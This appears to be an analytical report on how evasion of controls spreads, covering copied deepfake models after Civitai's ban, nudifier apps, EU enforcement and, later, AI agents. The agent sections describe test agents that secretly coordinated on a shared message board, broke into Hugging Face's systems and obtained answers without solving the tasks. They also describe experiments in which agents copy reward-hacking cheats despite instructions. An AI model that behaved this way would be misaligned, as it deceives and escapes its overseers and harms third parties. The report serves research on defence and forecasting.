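Users started to organise an archive of copied models early in May, when Civitai had signalled that changes were coming but had not yet announced the ban. They sped up once the site announced it and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Some of them shared a program that copied models in batches. The notice gave archivists time to work, though announcing a deletion in advance is fair to a site's users.

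Models moved between sites even faster after the April rules. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses forbidden by at least one large hosting site, most of them sexual. Of the models that appeared in April 2025, 62% were on an archive site, and 79% of those arrived from Civitai on one day, 24 April. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published.

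It is more likely that a few people copied the models in bulk than that thousands of developers changed sites on the same day. The archive consists entirely of models from other sites, and the 3,820 archived files that Wang and colleagues traced to Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts. Because a few committed archivists can preserve thousands of image models that other people made, no tipping point has to be reached, and adoption models don't describe this process well.

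Wang and colleagues also report that 12% of the models were still available after a ban on their original site. The study could not count models that had disappeared completely, so this figure doesn't show what share of banned models survive.

### How much reach the copies lost

Finding a copy on Hugging Face took more effort than finding the original on Civitai. The people who re-uploaded the models gave them names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to go to a separate site and enter the model's old name, its old address or a code that identifies the file. Civitai had let people browse by tag and had run a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

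Nobody seems to have published download figures for the copies, so the loss of reach has to be estimated from other evidence. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts written between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to sexual deepfakes. It found 156 add-on files for imitating 141 female celebrities, or about 29 files a month. That is roughly 1% of the number uploaded to Civitai in December 2024. People also shared files outside 4chan, and the automated search missed some, but the gap is very large.

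The search by Wang and colleagues supports this. Across eight hosting sites, with data up to May 2026, they found only 935 models that imitated real people. They searched by keyword, which misses models with disguised names, so there must be many more. But a casual user would have the same trouble finding those models, so this weakness is useful for estimating reach.

The share of models that moved to the archive site probably understates the share of demand they could meet, because archivists probably favour popular models. If they had saved a tenth of the celebrity models, including the hundred most downloaded and a random selection of the rest, the saved models would have accounted for about 18% of earlier downloads. This preference may help explain why models on the archive site averaged 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 for those on Civitai. The archive also links to files on other sites,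 so its figures may include downloads from before the models moved.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and files on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and they suggest that the ban may have pushed sharing onto the forum. The rise is weak evidence of this because their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare it with.

The forum posts show that demand remained. Users asked for a picture 17,702 times but got a reply containing one only 62 times. Of the named users who began posting images during the study, 56% had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. A ban that leaves demand in place may therefore turn some consumers into makers, although people who already meant to learn would also seek out a teacher.

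This suggests that the ban sharply reduced casual access but did much less to stop people who were willing to search. The reappearance of 5,000 models doesn't make the ban a failure, because nobody had found the other 45,000 or so on Hugging Face. Those models may still exist, though, since anyone who had downloaded one could keep it.

### Editors that need no modification

By mid-2026 people could do much of this without a model trained to depict a particular person. An image editor changes a photograph the user supplies, so one picture of a classmate is enough. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited such editors on Hugging Face for the research group AI Forensics.

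The researchers started by collecting up to 100 of the most popular browser-based apps in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They used a language model to review the source code of the apps that produced images or video. Only 3% of these apps checked the output for sexual content, and none checked what users put in. An app's code doesn't show safeguards built into the model it uses, so the researchers also tested nine of the models, taken from the image-editing apps at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking. Seven of the nine complied when asked to undress a person in an AI-generated picture.

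Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but they powered the apps that visitors were most likely to see first. Seven of the nine complied with the researchers' plain request, without a jailbreak or any other evasion tool, so counts of modified models miss part of the problem.

To see what people wanted from such apps, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image editors on the site for a week. The editors returned an error message instead of a picture, and the researchers recorded the requests. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 650, were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests.

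The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise the apps for sexual use. It may be a lower bound for apps of this kind, but it is weak evidence about people who edit photographs in general. Someone who wants to remove a background can use any mainstream product, but someone whose request those products refuse has to look elsewhere. Users who got an error may also have reworded their request and tried again, and the number of people who made requests is unknown because the researchers kept no identifying data.

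Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas the Civitai models mostly imitated celebrities. Some of the other requests may have involved AI-generated faces, but the contrast suggests that people use editors to make images of people whom nobody would train a model to imitate. Editors also complicate the natural experiment, because if the number of celebrity models stays low, the cause could be the ban or a move to editors, which make such models unnecessary.

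### Warnings and responses since 2019

The first widely reported app for undressing people in photographs appeared in 2019. Press coverage warned the public about such apps but also advertised them, and Medeiros and colleagues cite reports that activity on technical forums rose sharply afterwards. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* described a Civitai feature that let users offer rewards for models of specific people. At least one request concerned a private person with no significant online presence.

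| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First widely reported undressing app | |
| November 2023 | Press report on rewards for models of real people | |
| May 2024 | | EU directive tells member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime |
| August 2024 | Uploads of celebrity models jump | |
| May 2025 | | Civitai bans models of real people; the US Take It Down Act becomes law |
| Early 2026 | Users make countless sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, some of children | |
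| 19 May 2026 | | US platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| July 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its audit | EU law containing the ban on "nudifier" systems enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | | EU ban applies |

Slow action explains most of this delay. The EU ban came about seven years after the first app, though legislators could have learned little from a single app in 2019 about the image models of 2022. Even counting from November 2023, Civitai took 18 months to ban the models, the US removal duty took 30 months to apply and the EU ban took 37.

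Civitai had the information it needed in its tags and download counts, which anyone else could also have collected at any time, as the Oxford researchers later did. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had also given payment companies a public warning by reporting that Stripe processed payments for the site. Once payment processors applied pressure, Civitai went from its first restrictions to a full ban in about a month. The pressure had hardly any effect on the makers, whose celebrity models had earned roughly $1,500 in tips altogether.

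The early laws also targeted the images rather than the tools used to make them. The EU directive covers people who make a sexual deepfake and then publish it. US law covers people who post the images and platforms that host them, but Medeiros and colleagues point out that it does not cover those who supply the tools. Even if either law had come sooner, it would not have affected most of the models on Civitai.

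The United Kingdom now has a 48-hour removal deadline like the American one, but the EU has no fixed deadline, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored*. They link one in six women in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography, but that figure includes leftover search results and pages that only place a woman's name beside a link to an undressing tool. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

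Before the ban, a researcher could count celebrity models by their tag, but this is now harder because many of the copies have meaningless names. Apps are easier to check. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports in an update of 5 August that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce these images, and had run it on Hugging Face. Sites that host apps could therefore test them this way.

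### The first days of the EU ban

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, as planned (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers using a "nudifier" system as well as selling one, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

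*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

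A site can stay online legally if its safeguards work. Mantzarlis reports a test in which ten sites were given a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six showed a nude version for free. Most seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent. The test makes it likely that the sites break the law but can't prove it, because the law protects identifiable people and the woman did not exist. To prove it, regulators would need to see how the sites process photographs, or test the sites with pictures donated by volunteers.

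One day is also too short a time to judge a law. NewsIreland.EU reports that the Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep such tools from spreading. Those requests may matter more than a letter to an anonymous operator, because Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies for infrastructure, much as Civitai depended on card payments.

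National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they are not equally ready. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new positions for its work under the AI Act, according to Köver. Austria had still not named an authority on the day the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the country's Green party. The law treats anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open-weight model as the provider of a new system, with full liability for it. An authority must identify that person before it can use the rule, and over 95% of the posts in the 4chan study were anonymous.

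## The spread of forbidden methods among AI agents

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. They too can get past controls and share working methods. A person who hears about a new evasion tool has to find it, try it and perhaps learn how to run it, while an agent can read another agent's method and use it in its next step. Thousands of copies of one model may be working on similar tasks at once, so a method that works for one copy will probably work for many others.

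In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six. The number doubled about every half-hour on average in the first three hours, but only 23 more agents joined in the next three. If the number of newcomers had kept falling by the same proportion every three hours, growth would have stopped at about 94 agents. Roughly 1,200 took part in the end, many of them from batches that OpenAI launched two and three days later.

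### Mentions on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent that a person has set up. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, about half of everything posted in the 12 days after the site opened on 28 January 2026. They searched the posts for keywords about 47 capabilities. Some capabilities were benign, such as Python, some dual-use, such as trading, and some risky, such as prompt injection (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions).

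Mentions of these capabilities doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. The study gives reproduction numbers of 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones. These figures can't show that mentions were sustaining themselves, because of the formula used to calculate them:

R = 1/(1 − f)

Here f is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability of the given kind by the end of the 12 days. For dual-use capabilities f was 71.7%, so 1/(1 − f) is 1/0.283, or 3.53. The result is above 1 whenever even one agent mentions a capability. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that what matters is how far above 1 the result is for each kind.

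That distance need not reflect copying either. Suppose 1,000 agents never read one another's posts, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning prompt injection. The formula still gives a reproduction number of 1.25, almost exactly the published figure for risky capabilities.

The formula comes from the epidemic equation, in which use levels off at a share of 1 − 1/R. It works only if the number of current users has levelled off and they all picked up the habit from others. On Moltbook, f includes every agent that ever mentioned a capability during a period that began the day the site opened.

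The result also depends heavily on which agents the researchers included. They left out agents that mentioned none of the 47 capabilities, and including those agents lowers the three reproduction numbers to between 1.09 and 1.39. If the researchers had searched only for dual-use keywords, every agent they included would have mentioned one, so f would have been 100% and the reproduction number infinite.

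The study's claim that the spread resists suppression has the same flaw. The study states that cutting transmission by 70% multiplies the reproduction number by 0.3, which would reduce it to 1.06 for dual-use capabilities, 0.70 for benign ones and 0.38 for risky ones. Yet the published results for a 70% cut combined with faster recovery are 1.12, 1.09 and 1.03, respectively. These match the formula with f reduced to 15% of its original value. The formula never gives less than 1, so no cut could have shown that suppression works.

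The doubling time is more informative, but it can describe only part of the period. Doubling every 12 hours for 12 days would multiply the number of mentions by about 17 million, far more than the number of posts on the site. Moltbook was also new, so posts on every topic were growing from zero. The share of posts that mention a capability would better show whether it was spreading faster than the site was growing.

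Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked for signs of copying in the timing of mentions. They compared the real dates with 1,000 random shuffles that kept the same agents posting in the same communities. Mentions of benign (p = 0.005) and dual-use (p < 0.001) capabilities were more clustered in time than chance would explain. For risky capabilities, nearly every shuffle produced at least as much clustering as the real dates (p = 0.993), so the test found no sign that these capabilities spread by copying.

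Even the other mentions could have clustered because of an outside event, such as a news story that many agents wrote about on the same day. According to the study, owners may also have given their agents similar instructions, and outsiders can't tell whether an agent or its owner was behind a post.

An agent that mentions a method may never use it. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and He, 2026) studied a network where agents publish problem-solving instructions for other agents, and found that 98% of more than 1.5 million published items were never reused. The network gave agents credits for publishing, so they mass-produced items.

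### Experiments on copying

Controlled experiments show that agents copy forbidden methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions required agents to report such a problem and prohibited cheating to pass the test. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

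Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

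A common shock, in this case a sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, also had a large effect. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had neither the sentence nor an example to copy.

The timing of a warning matters. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Vaid suggests this partly explains the result of a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no means of stopping its spread.

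Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a reproduction number for this kind of copying that, unlike the Moltbook formula, can fall below 1. Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions that passed an automated check, and a small share x of passing solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent that sees one cheat produces another, and u the chance that an agent that sees none solves the problem honestly. Cheats will make up about kxθ/u of the next round's passing solutions, so each round multiplies their share by

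R = kθ/u

If k is 5 and θ is 10%, R is about 0.6 when agents can solve 80% of the problems and 2 when they can solve only 25%. Cheating therefore dies out on easy problems, because honest solutions displace it, but grows on hard ones. In the experiments, the estimated R for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems was above 1 when the copied code included comments justifying the cheat, and cheating did increase from one agent to the next.

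Models vary widely in their willingness to copy cheats. When Hu and colleagues showed agents ten solutions from a model trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did. A forecaster would have to measure θ for the particular model and task, but can do so before the agents are deployed.

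### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a system they all shared and turned it into a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it.

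The agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained an answer and to fail them for cheating, but it made no such check. Some agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for information about the scoring program, according to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses a published record of 1,206 agents to model who joined the attack and when. The record gives a joining time for 684 of them. For 32 hours from the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part. Around 04:40 UTC on 11 July, one agent found a much more powerful way into Hugging Face's systems. Eight agents joined in the hour from 05:00, followed by 38, 74 and 100 in the next three hours. By the afternoon, more than 85% of the agents on the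 board were attacking, and the share later reached 92%.

Wijk and colleagues describe the same jump, from about 20% to over 90%. On the evening of 10 July, a forecaster fitting a Bass curve would have had good reason to think participation had levelled off permanently.

The hourly counts are less exact than they appear, because the investigators had to reconstruct many of the times and relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse the material. They date the first working access to Hugging Face accounts to about 09:40 on 10 July, almost 20 hours into the 32-hour plateau, so much of the early participation in the record was presumably preparation.

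### When an attack seems worthwhile

Graber's model is a mean field game, which describes many similar individuals who each respond to the state of the crowd as a whole. Its central quantity is π, the probability that an agent assigns to the scorer checking how it got its answer. An agent that has cheated expects to fail if there is a check and to pass if there isn't. Attacking might let it alter the evidence and pass even if there is a check, but if someone catches it, it fails in either case. Attacking is worthwhile when

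π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

On the left, ψ is the hourly rate at which a lone attacker expects to succeed in altering its own record. M is the number of agents on the board divided by the number that ever visit it. The term a is the rate at which attackers find a method that would work for everyone, and ε is the weight, from 0 to just under 1, that an agent gives to benefits for others. On the right, η is the hourly rate at which an attacker expects to be caught.

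Setting M to its highest value, M̄, and solving for π gives the threshold:

π** = η/(η + ψ + εaM̄)

If all agents put the same probability on a check, and it is at or below π**, none attacks. An agent certain there is no check never attacks, since it already expects to pass. A more credible check makes attacking more attractive, provided agents think they can tamper with the evidence. If they can't tamper with it, ψ and a are zero and the threshold rises to 1, so no agent attacks unless it is certain of a check. Graber therefore recommends records that agents cannot alter.

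In this first version of the model, having more attackers makes waiting more attractive over most of the relevant range, because those attackers may soon find a method that everyone can use without taking the risk. Agents do not join in imitation of others, so any surge must have another cause.

### Why the early versions lost to an S-curve

Graber compared each version with a plain S-curve that has three parameters (height, midpoint and steepness) and does not include agents' beliefs. The error in this table is the typical gap between the modelled and actual share of the 1,206 agents that had joined by a given time.

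| Version | Source of the discoveries | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | None | 4.3 |
| One belief shared by all agents | None | 5.4 |
| One shared belief, attackers make a discovery | The model | 5.3 |
| One shared belief | The record | 6.5 |
| One shared belief, news arrives late | The record | 5.7 |
| Different beliefs | The record | 2.0 |
| Different beliefs, agents don't affect one another | The record | 1.9 to 2.1 |

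The first version has five parameters and still did worse than the S-curve, largely because all its agents share one belief. When attacking becomes worthwhile for one agent, it becomes worthwhile for many others at once. The model had 309 agents joining in the busiest hour, but only 100 did. Graber found solutions for 3,454 parameter settings, and none of them produced the 32-hour plateau.

Delaying the news of each discovery spread out the surge but produced no plateau. Letting the agents' beliefs differ spread out the surge and produced a plateau. In the last version, the agents don't affect one another, so a is zero and the threshold is η/(η + ψ). They also don't know when discoveries will come. In the best-fitting case, ψ starts at a tenth of η and doubles with each of six discoveries that the investigators had dated.

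The right-hand column of the next table is calculated from the spread of beliefs in that case, which is a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.373 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.

| Latest discovery | Belief needed to attack | Agents whose belief is above it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 91% | 19% |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 83% | 21% |
| 10 July, 11:55 | 71% | 26% |
| 11 July, 04:40 | 56% | 35% |
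| 11 July, 08:20 | 38% | 49% |
| 11 July, 11:10 | 24% | 67% |
| 11 July, 16:00 | 14% | 85% |

This is close to Granovetter's threshold model, except that agents respond to discoveries rather than to the number of others who have joined. About a fifth of them attack from the start, which produces the plateau, and most of the rest join in groups as the threshold falls. This version matches five of the six features that Graber set out to reproduce, including the plateau and the time of the surge. It underestimates the final level, with about 83% of the agents on the board attacking instead of 92%.

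The comparison with the S-curve favors the later versions, because they take the times of the six discoveries from the record. It would be fairer to compare them with an S-curve that could step up at those times. The good fit is also sensitive to the settings, since only 88 of the 3,001 settings solved without foresight beat the S-curve in the initial search. Nobody has measured what the agents believed, so the assumed spread of beliefs is the one that makes the curve fit.

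### Shock or imitation?

Other evidence points to a common shock. Of the 502 agents whose runs had ended by the fifth discovery, 13% had attacked, compared with 88% of the 704 whose runs ended later. Most of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour had their own reason to attack once attacking looked likely to work. Graber reports that the investigators classified these agents' motives and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 25 were acting on another agent's assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives).

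Imitation could still have contributed. If every agent had learned of the 04:40 discovery at once, the rate at which agents joined in should have peaked immediately, but it rose for four hours. Either news spreading gradually on the board or agents following one another would produce that pattern. Agents that first read the board after the fifth discovery and later attacked took a median of about 20 minutes to start. That delay is consistent with a response to the discoveries, but most of the other agents were already attacking when these newcomers arrived, so imitation could also explain it.

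A common shock is therefore a better explanation than imitation for the decision to join, although the methods passed from agent to agent. To help separate the two explanations, Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived at the same time with the same running time left, to see whether those with orders from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often. The published record doesn't show which agents had such orders.

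The incident also shows that a saturation level can be a poor guide to how many agents would adopt a method. The fitted S-curve levels off at 57% of the 1,206 agents, but that share depended on how many were still running at the time of the discoveries. If all of them had kept running and had joined at the later rate of 88%, about 1,060 would have attacked instead of 684. The attack shrank after an unexplained event ended about a fifth of all runs within 15 minutes early on 12 July.

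### Discoveries the model cannot date

Graber also tried to make the model produce the discoveries, by having attackers find them at a rate proportional to the number of attackers. In the version with one discovery, the discovery typically came 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. In a version where knowledge built up gradually, the typical delay was 20 hours. In these versions, no agent searches until some agent attacks, and an agent that expects a discovery does better to wait for others to make it.

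In the real incident, about a dozen agents made the discoveries or directed the work, around a hundred reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 used them. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. A model of the average agent could help a forecaster estimate how many agents would respond to a discovery, but not when the discovery would come, because it leaves out the few agents whose work determined the timing.

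Graber notes that discoveries came about once per thousand attacker-hours (one agent attacking for one hour). The gaps between them ranged from about 100 to 2,200 attacker-hours, so the average does not reliably predict when the next one will come. With about 66 agents attacking, as on 10 July, the shortest gap would last an hour and a half and the longest 33 hours.

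## Early signals and how much time they leave defenders

While an evasion tool spreads at a steady rate, a defender can estimate how long a control will last with one line of arithmetic. Suppose the share of people using the tool doubles once every D weeks. An alarm goes off when the share reaches a, and the control fails when it reaches f. To get from a to f, the share has to double log₂(f/a) times, so

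warning time = D × log₂(f/a)

In the worked example of overloaded enforcement, the rule collapsed once more than about 11% of users were breaking it. An alarm at 1% gives defenders the time it takes for use to grow 11-fold, or 3.46 doublings. That is 10.4 months if use doubles every three months, 6.9 weeks if it doubles every two weeks, and 41.5 hours if it doubles every 12 hours, about as fast as mentions of various capabilities doubled among the agents on Moltbook.

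Usable warning time is the total warning time minus the time defenders need to respond. In the table, 48 hours is the time US platforms have to remove an intimate image, four months is about one university term, and 12 months would be quick for a legislature.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Left after a 48-hour response | Left after a four-month response | Left after a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
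| Three months | 10.4 months | 10.3 months | 6.4 months | −1.6 months |
| Two weeks | 6.9 weeks | 6.6 weeks | −10.5 weeks | −45 weeks |
| 12 hours | 41.5 hours | −6.5 hours | About −4 months | About −12 months |

Halving the level that triggers an alarm gives defenders only one more doubling time to respond. An alarm at 0.1% instead of 1% adds ten months for the slowest tool in the table but only 40 hours for the fastest. Defenders who expect fast tools probably gain more from preparing their response than from a more sensitive alarm, for example by deciding in advance who may shut a system down.

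The formula gives too short a time if growth slows as the tool approaches saturation. If everyone might eventually adopt the tool, adoption that follows an S-curve takes about 4% longer to rise from 1% to 11% than the formula predicts. If only 20% of people would ever want it, the same rise takes 31% longer. If only 10% would, adoption never reaches 11% and the control never fails. Early data rarely show which case applies.

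The doubling time is also hard to measure. A tool that doubles every three months grows by 26% in one month. If each count can be off by 10% in either direction, the doubling time estimated from two counts a month apart could range from 1.6 to 23 months. Counts three months apart narrow the range to between 2.3 and 4.2 months, but by then the defender has used three of the 10.4 months.

### Slow recovery as a warning

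Use of a tool can also stay low for a long time and then jump, as in the threshold models, leaving no steady growth to extrapolate. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed watching how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. Recovery slows as a tipping point approaches, which they call critical slowing down. They had lakes, climates and financial markets in mind, but the mathematics also applies to the spread of a tool.

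In the bell-curve example, a mean threshold of 25% kept use at 0.8%. Suppose a news story briefly adds a few extra users. One period later, about 21% of the extra use remains. That share rises to about 41% if the mean threshold is 23%, about 61% at 22%, and 87% at 21.5%, just before the low level of use stops being stable. At 21.5%, the extra use takes about 17 periods to shrink to a tenth of its initial size, compared with one and a half periods at 25%.

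Ordinary random fluctuations also fade more slowly, so a forecaster can look for this signal without waiting for a news story. Each count resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations add up to wider swings. In the example, their standard deviation roughly doubles as the mean threshold falls from 25% to 21.5%.

These changes take a lot of data to detect. With 12 monthly counts, the estimated share of a disturbance that remains after a month has a standard error of about 26 percentage points, too large to distinguish 41% from 61%. Weekly counts would roughly halve the error, but few evasion tools have reliable ones, and the use of humanisers would also rise and fall with the university calendar.

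Critical slowing down also gives no warning of a sudden shock, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a new tool cut the mean threshold from 25% to 21% overnight, the counts up to the previous day would look normal. The November 2025 jump in uncensored models seems to have been such a shock.

Past successes at detecting these signs may also be misleading. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally switched state by chance. When they examined only the runs that had switched, the usual warning signs appeared just before the switch more often than they should have. A system usually needs several pushes in the same direction to switch by chance, and a series of such pushes looks like slow recovery.

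A researcher who looked only at the early counts of famous jailbreaks could make the same mistake. Avoiding it would require applying the same test to tools that never took off, but hardly anyone keeps records of those.

### One takeoff in a hundred

Early growth helps somewhat in predicting later growth. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues studied photos that people reshared on Facebook. They waited until a photo had a certain number of reshares, then predicted whether that number would double, which happens about half the time. After five reshares, their predictions were correct almost 80% of the time. The speed of the early reshares was the most useful clue, and predictions improved as photos spread further.

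Predicting whether a tool's user base will double once is much easier than predicting whether the tool will take off. A tool needs about 12 doublings to go from five users to 20,000. If half of the remaining tools failed at each doubling, only about one in 4,000 would reach 20,000 users. Cheng and colleagues predicted single doublings, which had roughly even odds, whereas a defender looking at new tools is searching for a rare event.

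Suppose 1 in 100 tools spreads widely, and a warning system flags 80% of those that do and 10% of those that don't. Among 1,000 tools, it would flag 8 of the 10 that spread widely and 99 of the 990 that don't. Only 8 of the 107 flagged tools, or about 7.5%, would spread widely.

For half of all alarms to be correct, the test could raise one for only 0.8% of the tools that don't take off. Defenders could instead repeat the test. If its errors were independent, a second alarm for the same tool would raise the probability of a takeoff to 39%, and a third would raise it to 84%. But only about half of the tools that take off would set off all three alarms. Running three tests one doubling time apart would also use up two of the 3.46 doublings between 1% and 11%.

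An alarm that is right 7.5% of the time can still be worth acting on if the response takes little effort. If responding always prevents the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the damage would be more than about 13 times as great as the burden of responding. One such alarm could justify a developer spending an hour checking whether a reported jailbreak works, but it would not justify a university redesigning its exams.

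### Forecasting attacks on software flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts rare events in computer security. Each day, it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed software flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. The original version forecast a year ahead, but the developers shortened the period because users wanted to know what to fix in their next round of updates.

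The third version uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, such as its age, the software's maker and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on attacks in December 2022. Of all listed flaws, 3.5% scored at least 0.36, and attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of these during the month. Fixing every flaw with that score would have covered 67.8% of the flaws under attack. Fixing every flaw with a severity rating of at least 9.7 out of 10 would have taken nearly four times as much work and covered only 32.3%.

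These figures imply that EPSS raised a false alarm for only about 0.8% of the flaws that nobody attacked. If a forecaster of evasion tools could match EPSS's detection and false-alarm rates, and one tool in 100 spread widely, its alarms would be right about 47% of the time instead of 7.5%.

The scores also work well as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162. Giving every flaw the same score, equal to the share that attackers tried to exploit that month, would have produced a Brier score of about 0.040.

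But much of this success comes from predicting that attacks will continue. From July 2016 to the end of 2022, the system's sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws. Counting each day a flaw was attacked separately gives 6.4 million cases, an average of more than 500 days per flaw. Defenders who want early warning need to predict the first attack, which is harder.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It examined the EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws at the start of each month before the US government added them to its catalogue of known exploited flaws. Only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more, and 22.4% had no earlier score. Excluding the unscored flaws, the share that reached 0.5 is still only about a quarter.

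That test is somewhat harsh. Monthly readings can miss a short rise. A score of 0.1 means that attackers are expected to exploit one in ten such flaws, so one exploited flaw does not prove the score wrong. The test also does not measure false alarms, because it covers only flaws that attackers did exploit. Still, a defender who waited for a score of 0.5 would have had no warning for about four in five of these flaws.

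EPSS has improved since then. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version in June 2026. This version scored 0.633 on data for which the fourth scored 0.514, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The company develops EPSS and has a commercial interest in these results. It could compare the versions because new outcomes arrive every month. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, sensors detect attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. The developers also learned from these outcomes that the third version was slowly getting worse, so they replaced it.

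Nobody has a comparable record of evasion tools. Even if a forecaster followed 1,000 new tools, ten took off, and the alarm caught eight of those ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A useful record would need a standard identifier for each tool, like those for software flaws, and regular measurements of its use, including for tools that failed. Developers of hosted chatbots could come closest, since their logs may contain both the first use of a jailbreak and every later use.

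### Signals from before anyone adopts

Defenders can also look for signals that appear before people start using a tool, such as the release of a powerful closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private. An open-weight model of similar ability usually follows some months later, and people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days. The lag between the closed and open-weight releases therefore gives a rough idea of how long a capability will stay behind a hosted service's controls.

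Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months. The lag appears longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of 16 October 2026. The July and October 2026 estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag is growing again.

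The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated attack on a company network it matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

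A lag of four to seven months would give a platform more than enough time to write a new rule. A university that needed a four-month term to change its exams would have at most three months to spare, and possibly none. A legislature that needed a year would be at least five months late.

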